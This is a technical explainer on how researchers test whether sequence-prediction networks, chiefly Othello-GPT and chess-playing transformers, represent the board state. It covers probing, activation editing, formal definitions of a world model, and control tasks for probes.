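# Testing whether sequence-prediction networks have world models

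## Sequences, states and what a world model could mean

A sequence predictor is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. The tokens can be words, as in a large language model, moves in a board game, or turns on a taxi ride. The moves depend on the discs on the board and the turns depend on the grid of streets, but the sequences don't show the board or the streets. When researchers say that a network has a "world model", they roughly mean that it has learned something from the sequences that corresponds to the board or the street map. Several groups have tried to define this exactly and test for it, but their tests do not all measure the same thing.

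Most of this work uses games, puzzles and maps instead of ordinary text. An investigator can compute the true position after every move in a game transcript and check the network against it, but cannot do the same for a novel.

### Training on sequences alone

Training needs nothing but a large pile of sequences. The training program takes a game transcript, feeds the network the first few moves (the prefix), and reads off a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then looks up the move that actually came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that move. A probability of one half costs 0.69, one quarter 1.39, one hundredth 4.61. Write m(a | s) for the probability of token a after prefix s. The penalty for a whole game a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is then

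−[log m(a₁) + log m(a₂ | a₁) + … + log m(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁)],

which goes by the name of cross-entropy. The program nudges the network's weights in the direction that lowers this sum and repeats the step over a great many games.

Nobody marks a move as legal or illegal at any point. Legality comes in by a side door: illegal moves never turn up in the transcripts, so any probability the network puts on them is probability it could have put on moves that do. The board game Othello, for instance, has four possible opening moves. On games made of random legal moves, the lowest penalty comes from giving each of the four a probability of one quarter and every other square nothing. Further into the game the squares that deserve probability depend on the position, so a network that somehow computed the position would predict better than one that did not. That gives a reason to expect a world model,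 though not a guarantee of one, since a large enough stock of rules of thumb might bring the penalty nearly as low. (Trained networks rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero. Investigators therefore choose an acceptance threshold ε and count a token as one the network allows if its probability is above ε.)

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, the Othello-playing network that much of the later work examines. They wanted to know how much a network can learn from sequences alone, so they gave it as little other information as possible. Each playable square is a token, and each token starts out as a random list of numbers, so nothing in the input marks two squares as neighbours. If they had supplied the board during training, finding it inside the network would have shown only that the network kept its input. Kenneth Li points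 out in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023) that the designers of a system like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, instead wanted it to win, so they built in as much of the rules and the board as they could.

There is also a practical reason, which *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with street navigation. Engineers usually build a navigation tool by surveying every street and intersection, then running a search algorithm over the resulting map. If they instead train a network on turn-by-turn directions from a city's taxi rides, and the network recovers the streets, they get "a map of the city without ever mapping it". Researchers use sequence models with a similar hope in protein generation and chemistry, where they often lack a complete description of the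 underlying state.

### Othello as a list of squares

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Columns run from a to h, left to right, and rows from 1 to 8, top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The line may run along a row, a column or a diagonal. A single disc can close lines in several directions at once, and all the opponent's discs caught in those lines change colour.

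An opening from *Rules and notation*, a chapter of an Othello handbook, shows how quickly this gets involved. Black plays f5 and flips the white disc on e5, caught between f5 and d5. White plays f6 and flips e5 back along the diagonal to d4. Black plays e6 and flips e5 once more, this time along the column to e4. White then plays f4, which closes two lines, one down the column to f6 and one along the row to d4, and flips both f5 and e4. The transcript of all this is "f5 f6 e6 f4". The disc on e5 has changed colour three times and the transcript never mentions e5. (Four moves in, this is still a tame position. The same handbook has a beginner flipping seven discs with one move.)

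Four of the 64 squares are occupied at the start, and discs are never moved or removed, so a game is a list of at most 60 squares with no repeats. Some games end sooner because neither player can move. A player with no legal move passes, but the list doesn't record passes because the vocabulary of Li and colleagues contains only the 60 playable squares. A reader can see from the list which squares are occupied, but has to replay the game to work out the discs' colours and sometimes even whose turn it is.

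Different lists can also lead to the same board. After the opening moves f5 and d6, the continuations c3 d3 c4 and c4 d3 c3 produce the same position, with White to move. The same moves are therefore legal after both five-move prefixes. A network that tracks the board correctly should treat the two prefixes alike from there on, although its inputs differ.

### States and the Myhill–Nerode theorem

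The state is whatever facts about the world, after a given prefix, settle what can happen next. In Othello these are the board and the player to move. For a taxi ride they are the current intersection and the destination. A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is the standard mathematical description of a world of this kind. It consists of

- a finite set of states, one of them the start state;
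- a finite set of tokens;
- a rule T that gives the next state T(q, a) for each state q and token a;
- a set of accepting states, which decide which sequences count as legal.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple DFA in which every state is accepting except a single reject state. An illegal token leads to the reject state, and nothing leads out of it, so a sequence that has broken the rules stays illegal. Because a DFA is deterministic, a probability distribution over the states has to replace the single state for worlds with dice or hidden cards.

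States can also be defined from the sequences alone, without mentioning a board. A suffix is a continuation of a prefix. Two prefixes s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every suffix x, the sequence s₁x is legal exactly when s₂x is. Equivalent prefixes form classes. In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved what is now called the Myhill–Nerode theorem, that some DFA describes the legal sequences if and only if the number of classes is finite. The smallest such DFA has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states.

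If two prefixes lead a DFA to the same state, any suffix will take it to the same state after either prefix, so the prefixes are equivalent. A DFA therefore needs at least as many states as there are classes. Conversely, the classes themselves can serve as states, with token a taking the class of s to the class of sa. The result doesn't depend on which prefix we choose from a class, because if s₁ and s₂ allow the same suffixes, they allow the same suffixes beginning with a, and so s₁a and s₂a are equivalent too.

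A small example, cut down from one that Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use in their experiments, makes this concrete. A token walks along a line of three positions, starting at position 1. The moves are left (L), right (R) and stay (S). Moving left is illegal at position 1 and moving right is illegal at position 3. The legal prefixes fall into three classes:

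| Class | Some prefixes in it | Legal next moves and where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | the empty prefix, S, RL, RRLL | S to 1, R to 2 |
| Position 2 | R, RS, RRL | L to 1, S to 2, R to 3 |
| Position 3 | RR, RSR, RRS | L to 2, S to 3 |

A one-move suffix separates each pair of positions. L is legal from positions 2 and 3 but not from position 1, so it separates 1 from both of the others. R separates 2 from 3, because it is legal from 2 but not from 3. The illegal prefixes, such as L on its own, form one further class, the reject state. Each of the 5,741 legal sequences of exactly ten moves belongs to one of the three classes in the table.

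The separating suffixes are this short only because the line is short. On a line of five positions, all three moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, so it takes two moves to tell 2 from 3. LL is legal from 3 but runs off the end from 2. Vafa and colleagues note that two different Othello boards can also have the same legal next moves. A list of legal next moves can therefore leave out much of the state.

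The classes can also be coarser than the state an investigator has in mind. All finished games of Othello belong to a single class, because no move is legal after any of them, even though their final boards and winners differ. The theorem gives the minimum one has to track to know which sequences are legal. Whether a network should track more, such as the full board, depends on what one wants to claim about the network.

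### Two senses of "world model"

People use "world model" to mean either a representation of the current state or a model of how actions change the state. On the line, a representation of the current state is something in the network that differs according to whether the token is at 1, 2 or 3. A model of how actions change the state takes a position and a move and gives the next position, as T does in a DFA.

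The literature has not settled on whether a "world model" represents the current state, predicts future states, or does both. Zhihui Zhu, whose *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", adopts a definition broad enough for both. *Physical AI* (2026) treats representation and prediction as two interdependent aspects of a single model. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), describes two partly overlapping senses, understanding the present and predicting the future, and argues that for physical systems understanding should come first. For sequence predictors, the most careful wording is probably in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), which restricts the term to representing the current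 state and leaves the simulation of actions to future work. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, the term usually means a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

A representation of the current state can exist without any model of how the state changes. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but if Mercury and Earth are aligned at noon today, the map doesn't help predict their relative positions at noon tomorrow. That requires at least an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets.

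A sequence predictor could well be like the map. It receives the whole prefix every time it makes a prediction, so on the line it could compute each position from scratch by subtracting the number of lefts from the number of rights. It would then need no component that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. An investigator who finds the position in its activations has evidence that the predictor represents the current state, but would need another experiment to learn anything about T.

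### What an investigator can ask

In the Gradient essay, Li tells a story about a crow that sits outside a window, out of sight of the board, while two friends play Othello and call out their moves. After many games the crow begins to call out moves too, and they are nearly always legal. One of the players then finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current position. The other player rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the rearranged position.

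The birdseed corresponds to the question of whether the state can be read from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To test this, the investigator records the activations after each of many prefixes and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the state from them. In the line example, the probe would output 1, 2 or 3.

A probe may succeed by reading information that the network doesn't use in its predictions. To test whether the network uses the state, the investigator edits the activations until the probe reports position 2 instead of position 1, then checks whether the network now gives "left" a substantial probability.

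Other tests use only the network's outputs and check whether the continuations it allows respect the state. The prefixes S and RL both end at position 1, so the network should allow the same suffixes after both. The prefixes S and R end at different positions, and the network should allow L only after R. Scores based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem measure how well a network treats prefixes alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they don't. A harsher test searches for a legal sequence after which the network predicts something illegal. Not everyone would say that a network that passes these tests has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a stored table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They use the term to describe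 how a network works inside, whereas Vafa and colleagues define recovery of the world by which sequences a network can generate.

Vafa and colleagues study whether what a network newly learns depends on the state. On the line, an investigator would randomly label each position 0 or 1, train the network a little further on a handful of prefixes with their labels, and then have it predict the labels of other prefixes. If what the network learns depends only on the position, it should give the same label to any two prefixes that end at the same position, whatever the random labelling. The investigator would repeat this with many random labellings, since one agreement could be luck.

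The last question is whether competence alone implies a world model, which is a matter more of proof than of measurement. It arises for goal-conditioned agents, policies that take a history and a goal and return an action. For example, an agent on the line might reliably carry out instructions such as "reach position 3, then go back to 1". *General agents contain world models* (2025) is about whether an agent that succeeds at enough such goals must contain a model of how actions change the state, one that an outsider could extract from its choices. A network trained to continue Othello transcripts does not take goals as input, so applying any such theorem to it requires a separate argument.

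## Reading the board from an Othello-playing network

Li and colleagues developed a procedure for probing and editing the activations of Othello-GPT, and most later studies repeat it with small changes. Within a year, a study that changed the labels for the squares reversed part of their conclusion.

### Training the network and checking its moves

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It represents each move in the list by 512 numbers. Each layer updates these numbers, partly by mixing in numbers from earlier moves, and the updated numbers are called the layer's activations. A final step converts the 512 numbers at the latest move into a probability for each of the 60 playable squares.

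Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on about 140,000 "championship" games from two online archives and another on 20 million "synthetic" games of random legal moves. The players in the championship games were presumably trying to win. They then ran the next-token test, which measures how often the move a network rates most probable is legal in the true position. On games outside the training data, that move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic copy, 5.17% for the championship copy, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

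A network might get such a score by storing transcripts. To test this, Li and colleagues generated another 20 million games, none of which opened with c5, one of the four possible first moves. This removes a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on these games was still wrong only 0.02% of the time on the missing ones, so it can't have been looking up stored move lists. (It may have met some of the same boards in training through other move orders, but it receives only the moves, and those sequences were new to it.)

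### Fitting one classifier per square

From here on, the network's weights stay fixed. The investigator runs the network on many games and saves the 512 activations from one layer after each move. A short program replays the moves and labels each of the 64 squares black, white or empty to match each saved set of activations. For each square, the investigator fits a three-way classifier that predicts the label from the activations, using 80% of the examples, and counts its errors on the other 20%. The investigator then repeats the process for the next layer.

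Li and colleagues tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the largest sum:

p(x) = softmax(Wx),

where x is the list of activations, W is a table of weights with one row per label, and softmax turns the three sums into probabilities. Their nonlinear probe has an extra step in the middle:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)),

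where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. This lets the probe combine activations in ways that no weighted sum can.

Some of a probe's accuracy doesn't depend on what the network learned in training. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time, and even an untrained network's activations contain some information about the input moves. Li and colleagues therefore fitted the same probes to an untrained network. Linear probes did little better on the trained network than on the untrained one, with lowest error rates of 20.4% and 26.7% respectively. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the trained network's seventh layer, compared with at least 25.4% on the untrained network. On the championship network, the best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4%.

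From this gap they concluded that the network does represent the board, but in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Editing the activations

Li and colleagues next edited the activations, to see whether the network uses the board when it predicts moves. They used the probe to make the edit. When fitting a probe, one adjusts its weights until its output matches the board. Here they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the activations instead, until the probe reported a board B′ that differed from the original in one square. Each step of the adjustment is

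x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where L is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and the new board, and α sets the size of the step.

An edit at a single layer tends not to last. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer and the next layer changed it back, because that layer also draws on the unedited activations of earlier moves. They therefore edited only the latest move's activations, at the fourth layer and every layer after it.

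The researchers scored the result on 1,000 positions. If the edited board has N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each wrong move therefore counts as two errors, because it also displaces a legal move. Without the edit, the average was 2.68 errors, so changing one square typically makes only one or two of the network's moves wrong. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12, or roughly one wrong move in every 17 positions.

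They ran another 1,000 cases on boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is probably the more impressive result. The network can't have learned from transcripts which moves go with such boards, yet its predictions still matched the rules of Othello.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players. The rules are the same for each, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. The categories "mine" (discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's discs) are therefore more useful than "black" and "white". Black discs are "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's.

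Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, fitted linear probes with these labels to the synthetic network that Li and colleagues had released. On this same network, linear probe accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of the best nonlinear probe for black and white. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got nearly the same figures from an eight-layer network they trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly at each layer.

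| Network and probe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, nonlinear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 74.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Trained, linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Trained, nonlinear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
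| Trained, linear, mine/yours (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Take a square with a disc on it. Let h be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let b be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when h and b have the same sign. Suppose a linear probe can read h and b from the activations and computes the score w₁h + w₂b + w₃, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

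w₁ + w₂ + w₃ > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + w₃ > 0,

and adding them gives w₃ > 0. The two white cases require

w₁ − w₂ + w₃ < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + w₃ < 0,

which add up to w₃ < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four. A linear probe for colour will therefore fail even if the network represents h and b perfectly, unless the network happens to store the colour separately as well. A nonlinear probe can work out the colour from h and b by itself, which may be all that the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues were doing.

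The same reasoning explains the 75% figure. A linear probe can easily identify which squares are empty, since the moves show which squares have been filled. Averaged over a game, a little under half the squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 73%.

The new labels also made editing simpler. A linear probe has one direction in the activations for each label, and Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at each layer. To flip a disc, they pushed the activations towards "mine" or "yours", which left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. To erase a disc, they pushed towards "empty", which left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

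Nanda and colleagues found signs of the same coding elsewhere in the network. Some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier moves to later ones, draw only on the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only on the opponent's. A linear probe could also identify which discs the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network seems to use this information as well.

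Most later studies assume the relative labels, though the names for them vary. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), for example, uses "current", "opponent" and "empty". *MetaOthello* (2026) shows that linear probes with these labels also work on networks trained on versions of Othello with altered rules, although the probes are less accurate in early layers and in networks trained on a mixture of games.

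### Chess and seven language models

Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that Nanda and colleagues had little success reading the board from the Othello network trained on human games. This raised the possibility that the method works only for networks trained on random games. Karvonen suspected that there were too few human Othello games, so he turned to chess, which has billions of games online. He trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games in ordinary chess notation, processed one character at a time.

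Each of his linear probes assigned a square one of 13 labels: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. He fitted separate probes for White's turns and Black's turns, which removes the problem with colours. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network, compared with 74.7% in an untrained one.

For the editing test, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 40.5% when he didn't edit the activations. But in one example, deleting a pawn also made the probe's readings of the other pawns less distinct.

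Probing also worked on chess and on games played by humans. The result fits Karvonen's guess about the amount of data but doesn't confirm it, because he changed both the game and the number of transcripts.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic set, each model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models produced two moves in a row, their error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%.

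Their abstract also reports "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding". Yuan and Søgaard took the final-layer activations of two models on the same games and looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into the other's. In the unsupervised version, the procedure has to find this map without knowing which activations belong to the same moves. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets after the mapping, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. A reader could easily mistake it for the share of squares that a probe gets right, but it is calculated without reference to the true board.

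The highest similarity score is 97.2%, between the activations of Bart and Mistral. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 synthetic games, and Bart and Mistral each chose illegal moves about a third of the time, so neither could play the game reliably. The similarity suggests that different models learn similar things from the same transcripts. Testing whether they learn the state of the board would still require comparing their activations with the board.

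### Choosing the layer, probe, labels and baseline

Anyone who repeats the procedure must first choose which layer to probe. If the layer is too early, the network may not have finished computing the position, and the probe's accuracy will keep rising over the layers that follow. The best layer also varies between networks. Probes of Karvonen's 8-layer chess network were most accurate at layer 6, but in the 16-layer network they didn't reach that accuracy until layer 12.

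Choosing too late a layer is harder to notice because the probe still works. Hazineh and colleagues read the board almost perfectly from the last two layers of their eight-layer Othello network, but editing it there had no effect on the moves. Their single-layer network chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it, but its moves didn't follow the edits either. A four-layer network responded to edits much as the eight-layer one did. When a probe scores well but edits do nothing, earlier layers are worth trying, though it may also be that the network doesn't use what the probe reads.

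A linear probe may miss information that is present in a form it can't read, while a powerful nonlinear probe may itself compute the board from simpler ingredients. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate the second risk with a climate model. A suitable classifier could find jet streams in the model's output, although no variable in the model stands for a jet stream. Testing the probe on an untrained network is a partial check. A probe that computed the whole board from traces of the moves should also succeed there, and the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues did not. The probe could still be combining a few things the trained network has already computed, as it could with h and b.

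Wrong labels show up as a large gap between the linear and the nonlinear probe, like the one Li and colleagues found. A quick check for this mistake is to fit a linear probe only on positions with Black to move. "Black" and "mine" mean the same thing in these positions, so accuracy should jump if the labels were wrong. Replaying the game is a safer way to determine whose turn it is than checking whether the move number is odd or even, because a pass breaks the alternation and the move list doesn't record it. The network also seems to make more errors after passes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that its top move was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of those right after a pass.

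A probe's score should be judged against a baseline, usually the score of a probe on an untrained network. That baseline isn't always sensible. Nanda and colleagues report between 34% and 37% for theirs, which is worse than answering "empty" every time, so something probably went wrong in fitting that probe. Garg recommends a stricter baseline, a classifier that uses simple facts about the move list instead of the network. His most detailed version, which uses who placed each disc and how long ago but doesn't account for flips, classifies 80% of squares correctly.

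The linear probe for black and white scored 74% in the same experiment, so it provided no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. With relative labels, the simple classifier reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, which covers 92% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. The nonlinear probe for black and white covered 45% of that distance. (Garg fitted his probes on fewer positions than the original studies, so they probably understate what the network contains.)

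### Late in the game

The evidence is less clear towards the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final output step to the activations at each layer, which shows what it would predict if it stopped there. They compared this with the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right. From about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often as the game went on. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to use shortcuts that don't need the whole position. The probes also become less accurate at this stage.

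Findings differ somewhat on whether editing still works late in the game. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits had the most effect in the middle layers and early in the game. Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions from after move 30 and still cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The difference may be due to their methods. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and compared all the network's output scores, while Nanda and colleagues edited many layers and checked only which moves scored highest.

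The network's play also gets slightly worse. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises over the game, to 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because the next-token test covers only the most probable move.

The main result has held up well despite these complications. Researchers can read the board from the activations of a network trained on random Othello games, and when they edit the board encoded in those activations, the network's moves change to match.

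## Deciding whether a probe result shows a world model

Whether Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board counts as a world model depends on the definition of the term. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg based a definition on the probing procedure. It covers representations of the current state and includes conditions to exclude trivial cases.

### The definition

The definition starts with a world W and an observation function α, which turns a situation in the world into an input for the network. The investigator cuts the network f at some layer, so that f₁ covers everything from the input to the activations Z at that layer, and f₂ covers everything from there to the output. A world model is a space M of simplified descriptions of the world, together with two maps into it. The map φ₁ goes there directly from the world, and g goes there from the activations. The two routes have to agree:

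φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

where ∘ means that the functions apply from right to left. The symbols have these meanings for Othello-GPT:

| Symbol | Meaning for Othello-GPT |
|---|---|
| W | Games in progress, with the moves so far and the discs on the board |
| α | Writing down the list of squares played |
| f₁ | The layers up to the probed one |
| Z | The activations at that layer |
| f₂ | The remaining layers, which end in a score for each of 60 squares |
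| M | "Mine", "yours" or "empty" for each of 64 squares |
| g | The probe |
| φ₁ | Reading the squares off the real board, from the side of the player to move |

The equation then means that the board the probe predicts matches the real one. No trained network satisfies this exactly, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation.

Without limits on φ₁ and g, every network would pass. Someone could choose any function of the activations as g and define φ₁ as g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, which would make M a "description" of the world that nobody could interpret. Requiring φ₁ to be simple prevents this. A simple φ₁ is easy to define for Othello, but there is no mathematical formula for φ₁ if W includes, say, the mood of someone writing a review. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest using judgements that a person can readily make, and admit that this is vague.

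An unrestricted g could decode the move list from the activations and replay the game itself. This would satisfy the equation but show only that f₁ preserved the moves. Researchers therefore restrict g in advance to a class of simple maps, usually linear ones.

The map used to make edits needs the same limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm, so that edits made through the map change the output as the algorithm predicts. In one experiment, such edits succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

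### Conditions that exclude trivial cases

A world model is "learned" if no simple map from the input gives M. If a linear map recovers M as well from the raw input as from the activations, the probe's success is not due to f₁. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg show how much an input can contain with a theorem by Floris Takens. Suppose a system of n variables follows a fixed smooth rule, and an instrument records one number at each step. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 consecutive readings are enough to reconstruct the full state, so a system with two variables needs only five. The activations of a network trained to predict the next reading may represent that system's full state, but so does a list of five readings copied from the network's input.

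Their other example is word co-occurrence, or how often words appear near each other. Simple linear projections of these counts already capture relations such as country and capital. A linear map of geography inside a language model may therefore come almost directly from the data.

A world model is "emergent" if no simple map from the output gives M. A network trained to rate the sentiment of reviews has to represent sentiment somewhere on the way to its answer, so finding it there is no surprise. (Many people use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

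A model can be learned and emergent without affecting the output. The activations might consist of two parts, with the board in one and everything that f₂ uses in the other. A world model is "causal" if it predicts some aspect of the output. If h extracts that aspect from the output and φ₂ predicts it from M, the condition is

h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g,

and the aspect has to vary from input to input. A world model is "causally complete" if M determines the whole output, so that f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate the difference with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracks the writer's sentiment. When researchers fixed the neuron at one, the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at zero, negative text. The neuron is a causal model of sentiment, but sentiment alone doesn't determine the next character, so it isn't complete.

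Testing the causal condition requires editing the network's activations. In ordinary games, Othello-GPT meets the condition whether or not it uses the board that the probe decodes, because the probe decodes the true board and the network predicts moves that are legal on it. The network's predictions can differ from the moves that are legal on the probe's board only after an edit has made that board differ from the true one.

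Finally, a "local" world model satisfies the equations only in some situations. A general language model might track the state of a small domain described in one text and have nothing comparable for other texts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local world models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

### Applying the conditions to Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT satisfies the basic equation well, since a linear g gets more than 99% of squares right.

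But only part of this model is learned. Apart from the four central squares, which are never empty, a square is empty exactly when its token is missing from the move list, so a linear map on the list can detect empty squares by counting. The network seems to do much the same. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention heads in the first layer record which squares have been played, and that the probe's "empty" direction points almost the opposite way (average cosine similarity −0.86). Straight after those heads, the probe separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

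Disc ownership is harder to compute from the input because flips depend on combinations of discs. Garg's classifier, which used simple facts about the move list, was much less accurate than the linear probe. This is good evidence that the network has learned ownership, although some other simple function of the input might do better than Garg's classifier.

The world model is probably emergent. An ideal predictor of random games gives every legal move the same probability, and different boards can have the same legal moves, so no function could recover the board from those probabilities. A trained network's scores for legal moves are not perfectly equal, however, and may contain some information about the board. An investigator could check this by fitting a linear probe to predict the board from the 60 scores.

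The edits show that the world model is causal if the aspect of the output is the set of legal moves. Each edit changed one square and usually covered several layers, but the definition divides the network at a single layer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect this complication in transformers, where several layers may read and rewrite the same information.

Causal completeness probably fails, because late in the game the correct moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. In case requiring the complete board was too strict, Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison, first requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct, then only the squares that make each legal move legal. The moves still sometimes came first, which suggests that the network has another way of finding them. But the network also uses the board model in the second half of the game, since edits to it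 still work after move 30.

### Checking the probe with random controls

The untrained network used as a baseline for the Othello probes is a random control function, meaning a random replacement for f₁.

A control task keeps the trained network but randomises the labels that the probe has to predict. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

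| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones, so its extra capacity was used almost entirely for memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer reduced the memorising considerably, but dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not.

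The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes, but low selectivity can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although another test suggested the opposite. The conflict seems to come from assuming that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels, when in fact they contain the identity of the word.

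The way an investigator randomises the labels also affects what a control can show. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a control in which whole sequences swap their labels. On a parity task, where the state is odd or even, probes trained on the real labels scored above 99.9% and control probes scored about 50%. This rules out that the probe only learned which labels are common at each point in a sequence. It doesn't measure the probe's power, because the swapped labels follow no rule and even a very powerful probe could only guess on new sequences. In Hewitt and Liang's control, the random tags recur in the test data, so a probe can raise its score by memorising them.

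Memorising is hardly a concern for the linear Othello probes. Each has about 1,500 weights per square, far too few to store the boards of millions of games, and Nanda and colleagues scored theirs on games it hadn't seen. The greater danger is that a probe computes the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Melanie Mitchell (2025) explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this is why the nonlinear probes didn't impress her. A linear probe isn't powerful enough to decode a move list and replay the game. She changed her mind after the linear probes worked and she and some collaborators had tried and failed to disprove the result.

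### Many narrow rules

The definition requires the board to be readable at Z, but doesn't restrict how f₁ computes it. Mitchell recounts that in mid-2024 a group of student researchers investigated that computation and conjectured that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron follows roughly this rule: if a4 was just played and b4 and c4 are occupied, mark b4, c4 and d4 as "yours". (Whoever just played a4 is now the opponent, so discs captured along that row become "yours".) The rule is wrong whenever d4 is empty, for example, but other rules can offset its errors, and together they nearly always produce the right board. The students hadn't ruled out a more compact procedure.

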